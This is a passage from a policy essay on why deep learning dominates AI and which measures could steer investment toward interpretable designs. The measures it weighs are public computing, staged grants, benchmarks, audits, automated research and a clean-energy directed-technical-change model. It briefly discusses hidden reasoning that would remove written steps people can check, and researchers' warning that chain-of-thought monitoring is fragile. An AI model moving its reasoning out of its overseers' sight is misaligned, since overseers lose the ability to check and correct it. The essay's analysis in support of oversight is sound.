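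This pressure also comes from outside large firms. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues, mostly at universities and public laboratories, trained a model with 3.5 billion weights on a US government supercomputer. The model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before choosing each word, and its answers to many reasoning problems improved when it made more passes. The researchers wanted a model that could think for longer without writing more, and mentioned as an advantage that it might capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words.

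Hidden reasoning is slower to train than written reasoning. When a model learns from written reasoning, a computer can process all the steps at once because the text already exists, but each hidden step has to wait for the one before it. Written reasoning also lets a model learn from the enormous number of explanations people have published, and lets engineers see where the model went wrong. These are commercial reasons to keep reasoning in words, but they would weaken if somebody found a cheaper way to train hidden reasoning.

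In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including Tomek Korbak and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning was fragile. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each new model and to consider the result when choosing an architecture. A developer who followed this advice might have to reject a faster design because nobody could read its reasoning, while competitors could still use it.

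## What could shift investment toward such architectures

Governments, charities and customers can direct money toward AI systems that people can inspect or check, but which measures would work depends on why deep learning is dominant. It may be dominant because data and chips became cheap for everyone, because a few firms own so much of both, or because it works better no matter how much is spent on the alternatives.

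### Matching the remedy to the cause

If deep learning leads because data is abundant, breaking up the companies that own the data would do little to shift investment toward more interpretable methods. Suppose a new training method is worth $10 million a year to a search company. If a court splits the company into ten equal parts, the method is worth $1 million to each, or $10 million in total. An inventor who can license it to all ten has as much reason to develop it as before. A break-up also wouldn't change who owns the text on the public web. It might matter if the new companies couldn't pool their records and each had too few to train a good network, but a tenth of a giant collection is usually still large.

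Breaking up large firms has more effect if ideas are hard to sell. If a method that needs a lot of data costs $3 million to develop and goes out of date after a year, the original company would develop it for its own use, but none of its ten successors would. Even then, the break-up discourages that method without making an interpretable one any cheaper. Forcing companies to share their data could backfire, since more firms could then use methods that need a lot of it.

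If deep learning works better, a subsidy for readable systems would have to be permanent. OpenAI's sparse transformers need at least 100 times the compute of ordinary ones, so a billion answers a year that now cost $10 million would cost at least $1 billion. To get companies to use the readable design, a government would have to pay the difference of at least $990 million every year, and companies would switch back when the payments stopped. One-off investment makes sense only for the part of the gap that comes from immature software or lack of tuning.

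The cause of low investment in interpretable models probably differs between tasks. In much of credit scoring and criminal justice, simple models already predict about as well as complicated ones, so the obstacle there is that sellers profit from secrecy. Research subsidies would not change that.

### Google DeepMind's case for the current approach

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan from April 2025, assumes that leading AI systems will keep relying on more computing power and data, on learning and search, and on better algorithms for both. It argues that any rival approach would start far behind. Companies have bought machines for present methods, and the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year for 14 years. Workers have learned the skills these methods require, and Coursera, an online education company, counted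 6.8 million enrolments in its AI courses in 2023. While present methods keep improving, a rival also means more risk for investors, a longer wait and the prospect that equipment and expertise will lose their value.

These advantages would exist even if a better method were available, so this part of the plan describes lock-in well. Only the claim that no mature rival exists is about merit, and a lack of investment may be the reason none exists.

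A forecast like this can help bring about what it predicts. If Google expects deep learning to continue and buys chips and trains staff accordingly, rival approaches attract less money. But Google had made most of these choices long before it published the plan, so the plan itself probably has little influence, mainly on safety researchers who are choosing a topic.

Those researchers have a good reason to follow the plan. The plan is based on the view that very powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030, so it favours measures that developers could quickly add to current systems. Researchers have to work on the systems people use, whatever they think of the design.

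The argument for inspecting deep networks rather than replacing them is stronger for one researcher than for a whole field. If there is a 95% chance that deep learning continues, an inspection tool has a 95% chance of being useful and a replacement has a 5% chance, so the replacement would have to do 19 times as much good when useful to match the tool's expected benefit. But the thousandth person to work on inspection tools adds less than the first, so it makes sense for some people to work on replacements. The 5% chance also depends partly on how many people work on them.

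The plan also defines the current approach very broadly. Its examples of real alternatives are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains. Steerling, the sparse transformers and Scientist AI all learn from data, so a developer could adopt any of them without leaving the current approach. The plan's case against rival approaches therefore counts little against these designs, although investment in existing chips still favours the designs that run well on them.

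According to the plan, investors will have more reason to look for cheaper methods if leading models keep getting more expensive, though most money will probably stay where it is. Cheaper methods would not necessarily be more readable. Hidden reasoning, for example, could save money by removing the written steps that people can now check.

### Public computing

Klinger and colleagues identify three obstacles for governments that want to widen AI research. Officials have an incentive to back whatever already works, especially if they believe their country is in a race. They also know less than applicants about how good or unusual a proposal is. Finally, government budgets are small compared with those of large technology companies.

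The problem of scale is easiest to see in public computing. In January 2023, a US government task force proposed a six-year, $2.6 billion National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give academics computing, data and software. The National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later, partly with computing donated by Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. The table compares the proposal with other budgets, including Brookings figures for 2019 and 2021.

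| Budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' first funding round | $9 million |
| Safeguarded AI, whole programme | £59 million |
| Canada and Germany's commitment to LawZero | Up to C$300 million |
| NAIRR, as proposed | About $430 million a year |
| US federal agencies' AI spending, 2021 | $1.5 billion |
| Google's spending on DeepMind, 2019 | About $1.5 billion |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Google's parent, 2025 | About $90 billion |

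NAIRR's proposed annual budget is less than two days of Alphabet's capital spending. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference in research spending, since much of what Alphabet buys serves its customers, but Alphabet would still spend more after any plausible correction.

A public laboratory doesn't need as much computing power as Google to find out whether a neglected design keeps improving as it grows. Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each capable of about 989 trillion operations a second. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, the whole machine could do the calculations behind Steerling-8B in about eight hours and those behind GPT-4 in about three and a half months. Nobody is likely to get the whole machine for that long, but a tenth of it for a month would be enough to train a model using eight or nine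 times as much computation as Steerling-8B.

Public computing could also make research less varied. If lower-ranked universities use other methods partly because they lack computing power, as Ahmed and Wahed suggest, free time on graphics chips would draw them toward deep learning. Europe's plans have the same drawback on a larger scale. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, to train very large models. To increase variety, a public programme would have to reserve time for unusual designs or pay for whatever they lack, which for sparse networks may be programmers more than chips.

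### Grants and salaries

Grants can support a particular kind of architecture if officials can recognise it. An applicant knows whether a design is new or just earlier work renamed, but the official may not. Klinger and colleagues warn that funders who look outside the mainstream will find proposals harder to assess and will waste more money.

A funder with $50 million could learn more by paying in stages than by giving it all to one team. It could give ten teams $1 million each to train small models of several sizes, then give $20 million each to the two teams whose results improve fastest with size. The small models' results would roughly predict how large ones would perform, although this approach would miss any method that works only at a large scale.

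Lotfi and colleagues recommend choosing partly at random among proposals that meet a basic standard, because reviewers' judgements vary widely. They would also treat disagreement among reviewers as useful information. A proposal that gets a 9 from one reviewer and a 3 from another has the same average as one that gets two 6s, but is more likely to challenge an assumption that most of the field shares.

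Brookings suggests paying researchers enough to stay in universities, as the Canada Research Chairs programme does. The pay gap between the top 1% in industry and the top 1% in academia was about $1.55 million in 2021, so closing it for 100 of these researchers would cost about $155 million a year. The money would also keep deep-learning researchers in universities unless the posts were reserved for work on other methods.

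Sustaining research on a neglected method costs much less. Klinger and colleagues propose estimating the minimum activity a research topic needs to sustain itself. If that minimum were 30 researchers at $200,000 each, it would cost $6 million a year. CIFAR's support for neural networks when they were out of fashion is an encouraging precedent, though unfashionable ideas that succeeded are easier to remember than those that didn't.

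Even the EIG essay, which opposes steering AI, considers research grants acceptable, because officials can award them without predicting how a technology will affect the market. The incentive to fund methods that are already succeeding is harder to overcome. ARIA exists to take risks, but it withdrew funding from a separate line of machine learning when mainstream models improved faster than expected.

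### New benchmarks

Klinger and colleagues list options for governments, including benchmarks that capture the strengths of other designs. A new benchmark is much cheaper than a supercomputer. One could limit every method to 1,000 training examples. Another could measure how accurately people who have inspected a model predict the effect of a specific change to it.

Lotfi and colleagues are wary of relying on such scores. Researchers don't agree on what interpretability requires, and some common definitions of fairness contradict one another mathematically, so a single ranking would have to favour one definition. Developers might also build models that are predictable only under the kinds of change the test covers. The test would be much harder to revise if a regulator wrote it into law.

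One proposal is for conferences to judge papers on several separate scales. Suppose a conference averages scores for accuracy and originality. A new readable design that scores 4 for accuracy and 9 for originality averages 6.5, and loses to a small improvement on an existing network that scores 8 and 6, for an average of 7. If the conference instead accepts the best papers on each scale, it takes both.

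A benchmark for readable systems would help researchers publish unusual work, but it wouldn't give a company any reason to use that work. DARPA's speech contests changed the field partly because DARPA also paid the contestants. The benchmark would probably need a funder or a large customer too.

### Buyers and the law

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in the US to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But an auditor can check whether a company ran its promised safety tests without knowing how its models reach their answers. The law will therefore probably create more demand for testing and good records than for readable architectures, unless auditors start expecting evidence about how a model works.

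A duty to explain individual decisions affects design more directly. US lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit. They can do this because simple models predict credit risk about as well as opaque ones. If a government imposed the same duty on translation services, they would have no interpretable method that works comparably well, so they would probably offer after-the-fact explanations of doubtful accuracy.

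A large buyer can influence design without any law. A defence ministry or national health service could refuse systems whose reasoning its own staff can't check. But a buyer who chooses too early may entrench a poor design, even if it is interpretable. Klinger and colleagues cite Robin Cowan's finding that early military demand locked the nuclear industry into light-water reactors, which were less suitable for civilian use.

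Klinger and colleagues suggest penalising algorithmic failures, environmental damage and heavy use of personal data, and doubt that targeted research funding would achieve much without such measures. A company that pays when its system wrongly refuses a patient treatment has reason to find the fault beforehand, and may value an interpretable model because it makes faults easier to find. A charge on personal data would encourage methods that need less data, as Europe's privacy law did slightly, but many of those methods are deep networks.

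EIG's warning about regulatory capture also applies to audit requirements. A $2 million audit would be a trivial expense for Google but more than a fifth of Guide Labs' first funding round. Limiting the requirement to large developers, as Illinois did, largely avoids this problem.

### Whether automated research would help

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could make neglected designs easier to try. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to company figures reported in Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

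AI agents reduce the cost of research labour but not of computing. Suppose a small trial of a new architecture takes $200,000 of researchers' time and $50,000 of computing. If agents do the researchers' work for a tenth of the price, the total falls from $250,000 to $70,000, and a funder can afford three trials instead of one. For a large trial with $1 million of labour and $20 million of computing, the total falls only from $21 million to $20.1 million. Automation would help people find promising designs but do little to help them show that those designs work at scale.

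Agents also need a quick way to tell whether an experiment has worked. Loss is ideal because a program can calculate it without human help. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes modern AI's abilities mostly to training a predictor on a very large dataset, a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than ordinary software design. He wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports Pachocki's view that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

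Programs can measure a model's performance more easily than whether people understand it, so AI research agents that work toward measurable goals will tend to speed up the dominant approach. Formal verification is an exception because a proof checker can determine whether each attempted proof is valid. Automated research could therefore help designs that come with proofs more than designs meant for people to read.

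OpenAI's own figures show how quickly the dominant approach can improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined the company's figures for 13 models. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. By Pachocki's figures, loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. That drop of about 0.15 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

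AI may not have caused the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is. gw's explanation is simple and fits the public record, so these data are weak evidence about automated research and better evidence that a rival design has to catch up with an approach whose progress can suddenly speed up.

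There is some evidence from other sciences that AI tools narrow research. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers in which such tools increased individual researchers' output but reduced the range of subjects they studied collectively. The analysis covers research subjects, not AI architectures, but it does not support the hope that cheaper research will automatically be more varied.

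A proposal in Pachocki's post could give companies a reason to favour readable designs. According to Kaplan's summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each company would set limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A company whose models are easier to monitor might reach that point sooner.

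Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a gap due largely to that stage. A limit on loss alone could therefore lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

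### When a temporary push could last

Climate economics offers a model of how a temporary policy can have a permanent effect. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous consider an economy that can use clean or dirty technology. Researchers in each field build on earlier work in the same field. Dirty technology starts ahead and has the larger market, so without a policy everyone improves it further. Leaving out some details, the reward for research is

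clean reward ÷ dirty reward = (clean technology ÷ dirty technology)^k

The exponent k is larger when customers can switch more easily between clean and dirty technology. In one of the paper's main examples, the elasticity of substitution is 3 and k is about 1.33. If clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, research on it pays only about 40% as much, so a subsidy has to multiply the reward by 2.5 to attract researchers. If clean technology is 80% as advanced, the subsidy has to multiply the reward by only 1.35. Once clean technology is ahead, researchers choose it without a subsidy.

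This result depends on clean and dirty technology being close substitutes. If customers can't switch easily, use of dirty technology keeps growing even after research has moved to clean technology, and the policy has to continue. In AI, readable systems are close substitutes for opaque ones in loan scoring, where customers mostly need a good prediction, but not in conversation, which no strictly readable system can do well.

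A temporary push may also fail if a readable design permanently costs more to run. Suppose the extra cost makes research on it half as profitable as research on its rival when the two technologies are equally advanced. With k at 1.33, the readable design would have to become 68% more advanced than its rival before researchers chose it without support. It may never get that far ahead if the extra cost comes from moving scattered numbers around a chip.

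In the climate model, a large enough subsidy moves every scientist to clean technology, and dirty technology stops improving. Research on ordinary deep networks is unlikely to stop, so the speed at which readable technology improves matters more in AI. A readable technology that starts half as advanced as its rival and improves by 15% a year would catch up in five years if the rival stopped improving. Catching up would take almost 16 years if the rival improved by 10% a year, and the gap would keep widening if the rival improved by more than 15%. Automated research makes this last case more likely if it mainly reduces loss.

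The analogy with clean energy has other limits. Electricity from a solar panel is the same as electricity from coal, but a readable AI system may behave differently from an opaque one. Governments can tax carbon by the tonne, but they have no comparable unit for opacity. Clean energy also had to replace much of the old equipment, while most of the new AI designs can build on ordinary deep learning. Steerling benefits from better chips and training methods for transformers, so it could keep up with a rapidly improving rival on a small budget.

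Steerling's concept layer is more like a filter on a coal-fired power station than a solar panel. A company can save money by removing a filter, so it will usually keep one only if customers or the law require it. The concept layer is only a small part of the model, so permanently requiring it might cost little. A sparse transformer that costs 100 times as much to run would need a large technical improvement before a modest policy could keep it in use.
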